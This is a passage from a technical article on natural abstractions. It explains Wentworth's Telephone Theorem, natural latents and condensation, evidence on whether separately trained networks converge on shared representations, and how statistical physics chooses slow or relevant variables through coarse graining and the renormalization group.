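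Someone also has to choose the layers, which can be moments in time or shells in space. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that different choices can give different summaries. Wentworth replied that influence in our universe travels locally, from each place to its neighbors, which strongly favors some ways of dividing up the world over others. Locality rules out layers that mix distant places together, but it doesn't determine which object to start from or which direction to move away from it.

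### One start and many destinations

The reader who found the theorem tautological also noticed that it varies only one end of the chain. M₀ stays fixed while the observer moves away, so f summarizes a distant layer in order to guess M₀. An abstraction of a nearby object should instead summarize the object in order to predict many distant things.

Along a single chain, M₀ can affect the layers after Mₙ only through Mₙ, so any summary of M₀ that is good enough for predicting Mₙ is also good enough for predicting everything after it. When influence spreads in several directions, a short summary may be enough to predict each destination separately but not all of them together. For example, if 1,000 switches on a panel each control a lamp in a different city, predicting the lamp in any one city takes one bit of information about the panel, but predicting all the lamps takes 1,000 bits.

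Wentworth later tried to remove this dependence on the destination. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) defines abstractions by the information that many parts of a system share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) found conditions that guarantee a translation between different agents' variables. Wentworth had already run simulations to see whether different destinations need the same summary.

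### How many numbers summarize a distant region?

The simulations were a first test of the claim in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that, for most systems, all the information relevant far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system. Wentworth scattered 50,000 variables over a plane and linked nearby ones in a network of triangles. Each variable was a randomly weighted sum of the variables that directly influenced it, plus its own Gaussian noise. He then picked small, widely separated regions of about 110 variables each.

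In a linear Gaussian system like this, the covariances between two regions contain all the information that one region carries about the other. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, separates these covariances into channels, each linking a weighted sum of the variables in one region to a weighted sum of those in the other. Each channel has a singular value, which is zero if the channel carries no information. Predicting one region from the other as well as possible therefore requires only as many numbers as there are nonzero singular values.

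For two regions of 109 and 129 variables, the largest singular values were about 599,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001. Allowing for rounding errors, Wentworth judged that at most seven were above zero, and probably only about three. When he compared the first region with a third, the largest values were about 750 billion, 59 billion, 250 million and 2,200, and the rest were much smaller. He again estimated about three channels, and at most eight. The first region's two strongest summary numbers were almost the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. Unlike in the panel of switches example, nearly the same short summary of this region could therefore be used for two different destinations.

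Wentworth enlarged the region to check whether the summary was just a list of the variables on the region's edge, which all influence has to pass through. The number of variables on the edge grew, but the size of the summary stayed the same.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a favorable setting. Wentworth set the strength of the links at the border between two trivial cases, one where noise wipes out everything over a distance and one where a single huge fluctuation dominates the whole network. He reasoned that a system that can be summarized at the border can be summarized on either side of it. The layout of the network mattered more than the strength of the links. In random networks where every pair of variables was equally likely to be linked, so that no two were many steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers, and those for different destinations often failed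 to match. Singular values also depend on the size of the fluctuations, so counting them shows how many channels there are but not how many bits each one carries.

Wentworth had planned to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating them as approximately linear within small regions. About six months later, he reported in a project update that this had failed. Chaos depends on paths that leave a small region and eventually fold back toward it, so analyzing only that region cannot show which information chaos will erase. He arrived at the theorem during the same period. He had derived the condition under which a step loses no information, then dropped it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic systems. Two and a half months later, he realized that because the amount of information keeps falling toward a limit, any chain gets arbitrarily close to meeting that condition.

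Wentworth ended the update hoping to soon have a program that could take a detailed simulation of a system and output its abstractions. In his plan for the following year, which *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* quotes, he admitted that this "basically didn't happen". He and a colleague had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but this basically did not work. Calculating "local" abstractions in an image-generating neural network went quite well, but he had not written up either experiment. The detailed evidence for short, shared summaries therefore came from linear networks, although he had developed the idea mainly with chaotic systems in mind.

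## Natural latents: variables that different observers must share

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth sought summaries that do not depend on the destination by looking for information that appears in many places at once. Any small patch of a spinning gear shows how fast the whole gear is turning, and someone who knows the speed can predict the average motion of every other patch. By contrast, the rattling of a single atom shows up only in its close neighbors. The idea also covers kinds of objects. A person can learn from almost any pencil that pencils usually have a graphite core, and expect one in the next pencil.

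### From distance to redundancy

Wentworth defines redundant information as whatever remains after many rounds of a procedure called resampling. With the genomes of many random people, each round discards a different genome and draws a replacement from the probabilities that the others imply. Where nearly everyone has the same DNA, the replacement has it too, so that information persists. A mutation that only one person carries is lost when that person's genome is discarded.

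Small errors add up here, as they do in a long chain. If a written record of a coin flip is wrong 10% of the time, almost no information about the original flip remains after a hundred rounds.

Wentworth argued that redundancy and survival over a distance are equivalent. By the Telephone Theorem, information that travels far must be readable from every layer on the way. Resampling one variable disturbs at most one layer, and the other layers still hold the information, so whatever survives a long chain also survives resampling. He also argued that, given everything that survives resampling, distant parts of the system carry no further information about each other, whichever layers you choose. A single summary would then work for every destination.

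Both arguments are sketches for systems with infinitely many variables. The claim about a single summary also assumes that resampling keeps interactions local, and Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of this was incorrect.

### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaced resampling with two conditions that also apply to small, finite systems. A latent variable is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't directly observed, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world and Λ a latent variable.

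Mediation means that the two parts are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

In the approximate versions, I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) and both entropies only have to be below some error ε, measured in bits. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions.

Each condition is trivial to meet alone. A complete copy of X₁ is a mediator, because once you know X₁, X₂ gives no further information about it. A constant is redundant, because its value is known without observing either part. A natural latent must satisfy both conditions, so it has to contain everything the two parts share and nothing that is found in only one of them.

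In the valve-and-puff model, let X₁ be the pair of bits at step 0, X₂ the pair at step 100 and Λ the valve's original position. If the valve flips only once in a million steps, Λ is very nearly a natural latent. Someone who sees only step 100 is left with about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about Λ, and the only other link between the two times, the puff, has lost practically all its information by then. If the valve flips once in a thousand steps, the uncertainty is 0.44 bits, almost half of the full one bit. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent in any Markov chain where, over some period, one component of the state almost certainly stays fixed and the rest gets thoroughly scrambled. Over such a period, the surviving consequences of an action are a natural latent between the start and the end.

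### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and some other variable Λ′ is redundant. The central theorem states that Λ then determines Λ′.

The proof for the exact case starts from the redundancy of Λ′, which means there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = Λ′ = f₂(X₂). Given the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and two independent quantities can only always be equal if both are constant. So each value of Λ determines the value of Λ′.

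In the approximate case, the errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

It follows that a natural latent is determined by every mediator, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they are the same variable under different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

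Wentworth and Lorell apply this to translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, each of which is a mediator. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

If Alice's variable satisfies the redundancy condition, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone, then Bob's variable also determines it, because Bob's variable is a mediator. The condition is also necessary. A copy of X₁ is a mediator, and so is a copy of X₂, and Bob might be using either. To guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, Alice therefore needs a variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine on their own.

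The guarantee covers only the information in Bob's variable and doesn't imply that Bob understands Alice's concept. If Bob has memorized every detail of X₁, he has her concept only in the sense that it could be calculated from what he memorized.

### A box of gas and 2,000 coin flips

A box contains single-atom gas at ordinary pressure, with a temperature that could be anything from 0 to 100 °C. Two cubes of the gas at opposite ends of the box, each a millimeter across, contain about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms each. The average energy of the atoms in either cube gives the temperature to within about 1.5 millionths of a degree, so the temperature is redundant. Because the atoms move chaotically, the temperature is also a mediator, meaning that once you know it, the detailed motions in one cube give you no information about those in the other.

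Both conditions hold only approximately, and how well they hold depends on how finely you round the temperature, because a finite number of atoms can't determine it to every decimal place. If you round to the nearest degree, either cube gives the rounded temperature with an error of a few millionths of a bit, but the cubes still share about 17 bits about the later decimal places, so the rounded temperature is a poor mediator. If you round to a hundred-thousandth of a degree, each condition has an error of less than 1 bit, out of the roughly 23 bits that the cubes share. The number of atoms in the cubes determines the best rounding, but someone still has to choose the cubes.

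Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a simpler case. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator because nothing else connects the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since someone who saw only the second batch can usually infer it. They are unsure only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the range. Their average uncertainty is 0.058 bits.

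By the theorem, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the limit falls to 0.058 bits. The median is not a natural latent, however, because the two batches share nearly 4 bits of information and the median accounts for less than 1 of them. A suitably rounded estimate of the bias comes much closer to being one.

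### Do the agents predict the same things?

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else, but the assumption is still strong because observers differ in their data, instruments and computing power.

In the earlier example of a million random bits and their encrypted version, two people can look at the same texts and correctly find different natural latents. Someone who has the seed can turn either text into the other, so for that person the million bits are a natural latent. Someone without the seed cannot find any connection between the texts and has to treat them as independent, so the only natural latent for that person is a constant.

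### Do they divide the world in the same way?

Alice and Bob also have to agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, because the choice of variables can affect whether information is redundant. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles on a line that are either both on the left or both on the right. If the variables are the two positions, each position reveals which side both particles are on, so the side is redundant information. But physicists often describe two particles by their center of mass and the distance between them. Then only the center of mass reveals the side, and the distance can be completely independent of it, so the side is no longer redundant.

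Wentworth again replied that influence travels locally, which favors the two positions. Jenner was not convinced, because a center of mass and a set of distances seem a reasonable way to describe many particles. Even if Wentworth is right, locality does not determine how large the pieces should be. In the box of gas, larger cubes would have determined the temperature to more decimal places.

### Does a natural latent exist?

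An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. The first condition is the Telephone Theorem's deterministic constraint. Few real systems satisfy both conditions exactly.

Two variables can share information without having a natural latent. For example, a coin flip and a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time share 0.53 bits. Every combination of flip and record is possible, so the only variable that each determines exactly is a constant, which leaves all 0.53 bits unexplained. Choosing the coin flip itself as Λ gives a perfect mediator, but someone who sees only the record has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. In both cases, the error is about as large as the shared information.

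Natural latents can also fail to exist even when every record is perfect. Suppose the Herald, the Post and the Courier all print the same national story. The Herald and the Post, which serve the same town, also print the same local story. Each paper has its own advertisement. A mediator has to include the local story, since the Herald and the Post share it, but a redundant variable can't include it, because nobody could learn it from the Courier. So the three papers have no natural latent.

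### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles cases like this. Abram Demski's introduction, *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk where clerks keep answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When visitors ask one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible.

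For the newspapers, the best system has one notebook for the national story, tagged with all three papers, one for the local story, tagged with the Herald and the Post, and one for each advertisement. If each item is worth 1 bit, a visitor who asks about the Herald has to read 3 bits, which is all the information the Herald contains. A visitor who asks about the Herald and the Courier has to read 4, again the minimum. With a single compressed file, every visitor would have to read all 5 bits. A condensation is perfect if, for every possible set of questions, the number of bits a visitor has to read equals the set's joint entropy.

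Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations match, in the sense that the contents of a notebook, together with those of every notebook that has all its tags plus others, determine the contents of the corresponding notebook in the other system. He also proved a version with error bounds for imperfect condensations. *A summary of condensation* shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which only one notebook holds shared information.

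Condensation is therefore more general, but it has a similar existence problem. In a perfect condensation, each answer alone must be enough to determine the contents of every shared notebook it draws on, so a perfect condensation is also impossible here if a record has a 10% error rate. The theory also starts from a given list of variables, which Demski recommends thinking of as "questions of interest to us". On that reading, two people will organize their notebooks the same way if they want to answer the same questions, but the theory does not specify which questions to ask.

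### The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis and its critics

The theorems describe what follows if a natural latent exists. The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis is a claim about the actual world, and Wentworth divides it into three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that is relevant far away.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
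- Convergence: a wide variety of minds and learning machines come to use roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest why different minds might converge on the same variables. A mind with limited capacity has reason to use the smallest variable that links its observations, and a mind that cannot rely on any single observation has reason to use variables it can recover from many. A natural latent has both properties, so convergence is plausible where natural latents exist, but this is an informal argument about what learning tends to produce. One reader pointed out that a theory of what all minds learn should also consider what a mind can learn from limited data and computation.

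In 2022, Wentworth described abstractability as "basically proven" for worlds with local laws, but noted that he had not yet dealt with the size of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected, as they had to the Telephone Theorem, that the mathematics does not show that the summary is small.

They also objected that information theory doesn't account for how a mind stores its information. Two minds could hold the same information in forms that nobody could feasibly translate between, much as nobody can read the encrypted text without the seed. Wentworth agreed completely and said this had become his main research topic. The 2025 theorem still measures translation in bits, so it doesn't resolve this objection.

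They also worried about the shortage of experiments, since Wentworth himself regarded the hypothesis as mostly empirical. He answered that he ran experiments when they would teach him something, and that these included some simple checks on small image-recognition networks. He said he was trying to find the right answers quickly, not to build an impressive defense of them.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent many hours questioning Wentworth about the mathematics. He wanted to know how a concept like "window" could resemble the energy of a gas. Wentworth answered that a window is something you can learn about from other windows, but the theorem he offered required infinitely many variables. Soares constructed an example in which the infinite case was not the limit of the finite ones, and complained that "there are only finitely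 many windows". Wentworth later acknowledged that he had underestimated how hard it was to extend his results to finite approximations.

The theorem about mediators and redundant variables largely answers this complaint, because it works for just two variables and has explicit error bounds. It does not address Soares's other doubt. He suspected that if the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be a huge number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which of them it pays attention to. Any two places in the world could serve as X₁ and X₂, and the theorem does not rank one pair above another.

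### Do separately trained networks agree?

Neural networks offer a partial test of convergence. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and researchers can compare the representations different networks produce for the same inputs. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as a sign that minds converge in practice.

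Some of that apparent convergence came from how it was measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity scores rise when networks use more numbers to represent each input or have more layers, even if their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs of inputs and measured how high the scores went by chance. They then compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text.

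Before the correction, scores that compare the overall arrangement of all the inputs rose with the language model's ability. For one standard score of this kind, the correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another score checks whether an image's ten nearest neighbors in one network match the text's ten nearest neighbors in the other, which happens by chance about 1% of the time. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the two networks were more similar in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also separates these two kinds of similarity and finds the same pattern with another distance measure.

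Untrained networks are a useful check because similarity between them cannot come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models and found that randomly initialized networks scored higher on overall similarity than trained ones. But *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared the displacements between representations and found that only the untrained networks scored close to zero. So training does produce real agreement, though only some measures detect it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

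The networks may agree because they have learned from the same material. Most train on overlapping collections of text and photographs from the internet, and people chose what to write about and photograph. *Displacement Geometry* concedes that full independence is unattainable for today's large models, but notes that vision and language models have little training data directly in common.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the objection on small networks by controlling how much training data each pair shared. Similarity generally rose with the overlap. They then trained pairs of networks on identical images, each showing a colored shape and a digit. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, their representations were less alike than when both had to name the shape, the digit and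 the color. Shared data and shared tasks therefore each explain part of the agreement. The effect of tasks is at least as important for an agent's abstractions, because it suggests that two agents could see the same world and still keep different variables if they had different goals.

Scientific models provide a test that depends less on human culture. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that read a molecule as a string of characters had representations that agreed significantly with those of models that read the positions of its atoms. Models that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best model. About five dimensions were enough to describe the representations of small molecules, and about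 ten were enough for more varied materials, with similar figures across very different model designs. This is some of the best evidence for small, shared summaries outside Wentworth's linear networks.

The agreement depended on familiar inputs, however. When models trained on materials received very different molecules, nearly all of them produced similar representations that held little information. The representations also depended more on the training data than on the models' design. These models had found variables that work across the systems they trained on, but not yet a universal description of matter.

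Even when networks share information, they may not divide it into the same concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that the hypothesis needs natural abstractions to form a roughly discrete set. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is any mixture of the two, and a mind could track two suitable mixtures instead without losing information. The uniqueness theorem does not rule this out, because it treats variables that determine each other as the same.

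Something similar happens with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, with 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in every run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the recurring features carry most of the useful signal. The others often come from a small group of dimensions that every run finds but each divides up differently.

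## Slow, conserved and scale-independent quantities in statistical physics

Separately trained networks can hold the same information and still divide it into different concepts. Physicists, by contrast, nearly all describe a flowing fluid with the same few variables: the densities of mass, momentum and energy at each point. *Projection operators in statistical mechanics* (te Vrugt and Wittkowski, 2020) describes it as far from obvious that so few variables are enough, since a fluid has vastly more microscopic ones. Physicists have several ways to explain or find such variables, and each requires them to make some choices.

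### Why energy, momentum and mass change slowly

If the air in a room is divided into small cells, collisions inside a cell pass energy between molecules but don't change the cell's total. That total changes only when energy crosses the cell's boundary, which takes longer for larger cells. In still air, heat takes about a twentieth of a second to spread across a millimeter and about half a day to spread across a meter. A molecule collides roughly once every ten-billionth of a second, so anything that collisions can change settles long before heat has crossed even the millimeter.

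Gell-Mann and Hartle, in *Quasiclassical Coarse Graining and Thermodynamic Entropy*, explain how this leads to equations that involve only the slow variables. Each cell soon reaches local equilibrium, a state in which its energy, momentum and number of particles determine the statistics of everything else inside it. The conservation laws supply five equations, one for energy, one for the number of particles and three for the components of momentum. These equations also contain the stress, the rate at which momentum passes between cells. In local equilibrium, the same five quantities determine the stress. Substituting for it gives a closed set of equations, in which the rates of change of the five quantities depend only on those quantities. If conditions vary gradually from place to place, the result is the Navier–Stokes equation, which engineers use for air and water.

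Conservation alone does not make a variable useful. The motion of an isolated classical system is reversible, so the present microstate determines where each molecule started. A molecule's starting position is therefore a conserved quantity too, but nobody could measure the microstate precisely enough to calculate it. Ordinary instruments can, however, measure a cell's energy, which is a sum over many molecules.

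Some variables are slow without being conserved. In an example from te Vrugt and Wittkowski, the total spin of a collection of particles in a magnetic field relaxes toward equilibrium but still obeys its own closed equation.

### What happens to the variables left out

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, named after the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig, is a general way to derive equations for a few chosen variables from the full microscopic dynamics. It treats every measurable quantity as a vector in an enormous space, where a measure of correlation plays the part of the dot product. Projecting onto the chosen variables separates the part of the dynamics that they account for from the rest. For a single chosen variable A, the result is

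dA/dt = ΩA(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s) A(t − s) ds + F(t).

The first term is a drift that depends on the present value of A. The second is a memory term, which adds up the effects of A's past values. The third is a noise term, which contains the influence of the discarded variables' starting values. The equation is exact, and the discarded variables still affect A through the memory and noise terms.

A room with thick walls shows how this happens. Let A be the temperature of the air and B the temperature of the walls, both measured relative to outdoors, and suppose that

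dA/dt = −aA + bB and dB/dt = cA − γB.

Someone who wants to track only the air can solve the second equation for B and put the answer into the first:

dA/dt = −aA(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−γs) A(t − s) ds + b e^(−γt) B(0).

The memory term appears because the walls have absorbed heat from the air in the past and now give some of it back. The last term depends on how warm the walls were at the start, and someone who doesn't know that temperature has to treat the term as random. A gas has some 10²³ discarded variables instead of one, and their combined influence keeps fluctuating.

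If the walls were thin and responded quickly, γ would be large. The memory term would then shrink to a multiple of the present air temperature, (bc/γ)A(t), and the noise term would soon vanish. *Multi-level Dynamical Systems* (2012) explains that, in general, when the discarded variables are much faster than the chosen ones, the noise at one moment is uncorrelated with the noise at the next, and physicists can neglect the memory. In the valve-and-puff model, leaving out the puff adds neither memory nor noise to the description of the valve, because the puff never affects the valve.

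The formalism does not determine which variables to choose. Te Vrugt and Wittkowski stress that the list has to include all the slow ones for the memory to disappear. Describing a fluid by its mass density alone, for example, assumes that momentum and energy settle down in the time it takes the mass density to change. Yet *Application of the projection operator formalism to non-Hamiltonian dynamics* (2009) notes that one can in principle project onto any set of variables. An equation for the position of one molecule would be just as exact as an equation for the flow of the fluid, but nearly all of its content would be in the memory and noise terms. The formalism can therefore be used to test a list of variables once someone has proposed it, since a good list leaves little memory and noise.

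### How coarse the averages should be

Gell-Mann and Hartle come closer to explaining the choice. Their quasiclassical variables are averages of energy, momentum and similar conserved or nearly conserved quantities over small volumes. Like the cells of air, these volumes can't be too small. A cube of ordinary air 10 nanometers across contains about 25 molecules, so the number typically fluctuates by 20%. In a cube 1 micrometer across, which contains about 25 million, the typical fluctuation is 0.02%.

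Quantum mechanics gives a further reason for averaging. If an electron can reach a screen through either of two slits and nothing records which one it used, the two histories interfere, and their probabilities don't add up to the probability of its arrival. Ordinary probabilities apply only to descriptions coarse enough for this interference to be negligible, a condition called decoherence. Interaction with the surroundings usually causes it. Even in deep space, about 10¹¹ photons of background radiation scatter off a dust grain every second, and their later states depend on where the grain was.

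The interactions that cause decoherence also add noise, so a description coarse enough for decoherence may still be too noisy for prediction. Gell-Mann and Hartle argue that predictable variables require averaging over much larger volumes. Conserved quantities work well for this because noise does not easily change them.

Too much averaging also makes a description less informative. If one cell fills the whole box, its energy, momentum and number of particles never change, so they are perfectly predictable but the description contains no events. The most informative quasiclassical descriptions are therefore as fine as they can be while remaining predictable. Gell-Mann and Hartle hold that these descriptions are features of our universe and "not a matter of our choice". They result from the laws of physics, the universe's initial state and a long series of chance events.

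Gell-Mann and Hartle also connect these variables to agents, suggesting that humans and other "information gathering and utilizing systems" perceive the world in quasiclassical terms because quasiclassical regularities help them get food, reproduce and avoid being eaten. The usefulness of these regularities also depends on the universe having started far from equilibrium and approaching it slowly. In a box of gas at complete equilibrium, energy would still be conserved, but no regularities would be worth exploiting.

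Of the explanations from physics, this is the closest to the survival proposal, but it is a hypothesis about creatures that Gell-Mann and Hartle don't derive. They also don't model a creature that learns or chooses variables. They say that everyday descriptions may cover only the parts of a local environment that such a creature considers worth its attention, and that planets, cultures and asparagus each have their own exploitable regularities. So even if physics fixes the finest predictable description, a creature's interests help select which parts of it the creature keeps.

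The physics is also unfinished. The best derivation Gell-Mann and Hartle cite, by Jonathan Halliwell, shows that averages over sufficiently large volumes follow classical equations, but its volumes are probably much larger than necessary. Gell-Mann and Hartle also leave open whether other, incompatible descriptions could be just as predictable and useful.

### Zooming out on a chain of spins

In hydrodynamics, physicists choose a cell size and keep it. The renormalization group is a method for finding how a description changes with scale. A physicist removes the smallest details, writes down the laws for what is left, rescales so that the new description looks like the old one, and repeats.

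The simplest worked case is the one-dimensional Ising model, a simplified magnet. It is a long chain of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbors tend to agree. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

e^(K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)),

where K is the strength of the coupling between neighbors divided by the temperature. Holovatch, in *Introduction to renormalization*, uses this chain to introduce the method. The first step is to remove every second spin by adding up the probabilities for its two possible values. For s₂, the sum is

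e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃)) = 2 cosh[K(s₁ + s₃)].

This equals 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they don't. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would favor agreement by a factor of e^(2K′). The two descriptions therefore match if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which gives

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K, or equivalently tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The remaining spins form another Ising chain, with twice the spacing and a weaker coupling.

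This is the valve-and-puff calculation in another form. Neighboring spins disagree with probability p = (1 − tanh K)/2, so moving one place along the chain is like one step of the puff. The puff's flip probability of 0.1 corresponds to K ≈ 1.10. Four rounds of removing spins reduce K successively to 0.76, 0.44, 0.17 and 0.03. Neighbors in the final chain were originally 16 places apart, and their correlation is 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.03.

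Apenko (2009), in *Information Theory and Renormalization Group Flows*, measures the information lost in each round by the entropy of the removed variables given the remaining ones. In this chain, the first round loses about 0.26 bits per removed spin, because a spin's direction can usually be inferred from its two neighbors. The fourth round loses 0.96 bits per removed spin, close to the maximum of 1 bit.

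### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

Zooming out leaves the coupling unchanged only at a fixed point. The chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and another at infinite K, where they all agree. Near the second, neighbors disagree with a small probability p, and doubling the spacing raises it to 2p(1 − p), which is almost twice as large. Even a tiny probability of disagreement therefore grows with repeated doubling until it destroys the order.

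In general, shrinking all lengths by a factor of b near a fixed point multiplies a parameter's small departure from its fixed-point value by bʸ. If y is positive, the departure grows and the parameter is called relevant. If y is negative, the departure shrinks and the parameter is called irrelevant. The flip probability above has y = 1, so it is relevant. These terms describe how a parameter behaves under a change of scale, not whether anyone cares about it.

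A two-dimensional Ising magnet has another fixed point at its critical temperature, where patches of aligned spins occur at every size. The only relevant parameters there are the difference from the critical temperature, with y = 1, and an external magnetic field, with y = 15/8. Zooming out by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the first by 1,000 and the second by about 420,000, while a parameter with y = −2 shrinks to a millionth of its size.

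This explains why very different materials can behave alike. The microscopic parts of magnets such as iron fluoride and fluids such as xenon and carbon dioxide have little in common, but these differences are irrelevant in the technical sense. Near their critical points, the materials follow the same power laws, as Holovatch notes.

The idea also applies to deliberately preserved information. *From Qubit to Qubit* (Levy, 2026) treats the error threshold for a quantum computer as an unstable fixed point. Each added level of error correction makes errors rarer if the hardware's error rate is below the threshold, and more common if it is above. A small difference in hardware quality can therefore determine whether stored information lasts.

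The chain is unusually easy because removing spins creates no new kinds of coupling. In two dimensions, removing alternate spins creates couplings between distant spins and among groups of them. Physicists usually get better results by dividing the magnet into blocks and replacing each block with one spin that points the way most of its members do. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) concludes that no single rule suits every system, so someone still has to decide what to keep from each block.

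### Choosing what to keep by what it reveals far away

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed using mutual information to make that decision. They divide a system into a small block V, a buffer zone around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. The new variable H is the function of V that maximizes I(H;E), subject to a limit on how many values H can take. The buffer excludes details that the block shares only with its immediate neighbors. This is very close to Wentworth's criterion of keeping the information that is relevant far away.

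They trained neural networks to find H from sample arrangements, without giving the networks the laws that produced those arrangements. For blocks of four spins in a two-dimensional Ising magnet, the network weighted all four equally, which is equivalent to the majority rule physicists use. Repeating the procedure on magnets of 128 by 128 spins located the critical temperature to within 1%. It also estimated the exponent that describes how correlations spread near that temperature as 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

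The second test was harder because the right variables look nothing like the original ones. In the dimer model, dominoes cover a grid so that every point belongs to exactly one domino. Physicists had already shown that its large-scale behavior depends on patterns that act like electric fields. The network found these patterns by itself. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that were strongly linked to each other but to nothing else. The network gave these pairs almost no weight because they carried no information about distant regions.

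Lenggenhager and colleagues explain why the best rule depends on the system. In a chain divided into pairs of spins, keeping one spin from each pair retains more information about the environment than the majority rule does, because the majority rule picks a value at random whenever the two spins disagree. In two dimensions, where a block has neighbors on more sides, the majority rule retains more.

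They also proved that if H keeps all the information that the block has about its environment, the new description doesn't need couplings of longer range than the old one. This supports the survival proposal, because it means variables chosen only for the information they carry can also have simple laws. But one or a few spins can rarely keep all of that information. When H keeps only part of it, the evidence comes from examples like the Ising chain, where keeping more information generally went with simpler couplings.

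Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, connected this criterion to the physicists' own definition of relevance. They used the information bottleneck, a method of compression that minimizes

I(V;H) − β I(H;E).

The first term penalizes remembering details of the block, and the second rewards information about the environment. β sets the weight given to each bit about the environment. The best summary is empty until β reaches a threshold, where the summary suddenly begins to track one feature of the block. It adds further features at higher thresholds.

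Gordon and colleagues proved that, for systems with short-range interactions at a critical point, the first feature is the most relevant one in the renormalization-group sense, provided the buffer is wide enough. They checked this numerically on a critical Ising magnet on a cylinder only three spins in circumference. The summary began to track the magnetization at almost exactly the predicted value of β.

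The formula also shows why so few features survive over long distances. On a wide cylinder with a buffer as long as the circumference, the factor that governs the magnetization's trace is about 0.2, while the corresponding factor for the energy is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. An observer on the far side would therefore need to value information extremely highly for the energy to be worth tracking.

These results make the choice of variables far less arbitrary, but some choice remains. Gordon and colleagues state that features of data are relevant only relative to a task, and here the task is to predict what lies beyond the buffer. The physicist sets the size of the block, the width of the buffer and the size of the summary. The method also measures correlations in samples from a system at equilibrium, so a variable that is informative about a distant region is not necessarily one an agent could use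 to change that region.

### How coarse observation hides most parameters

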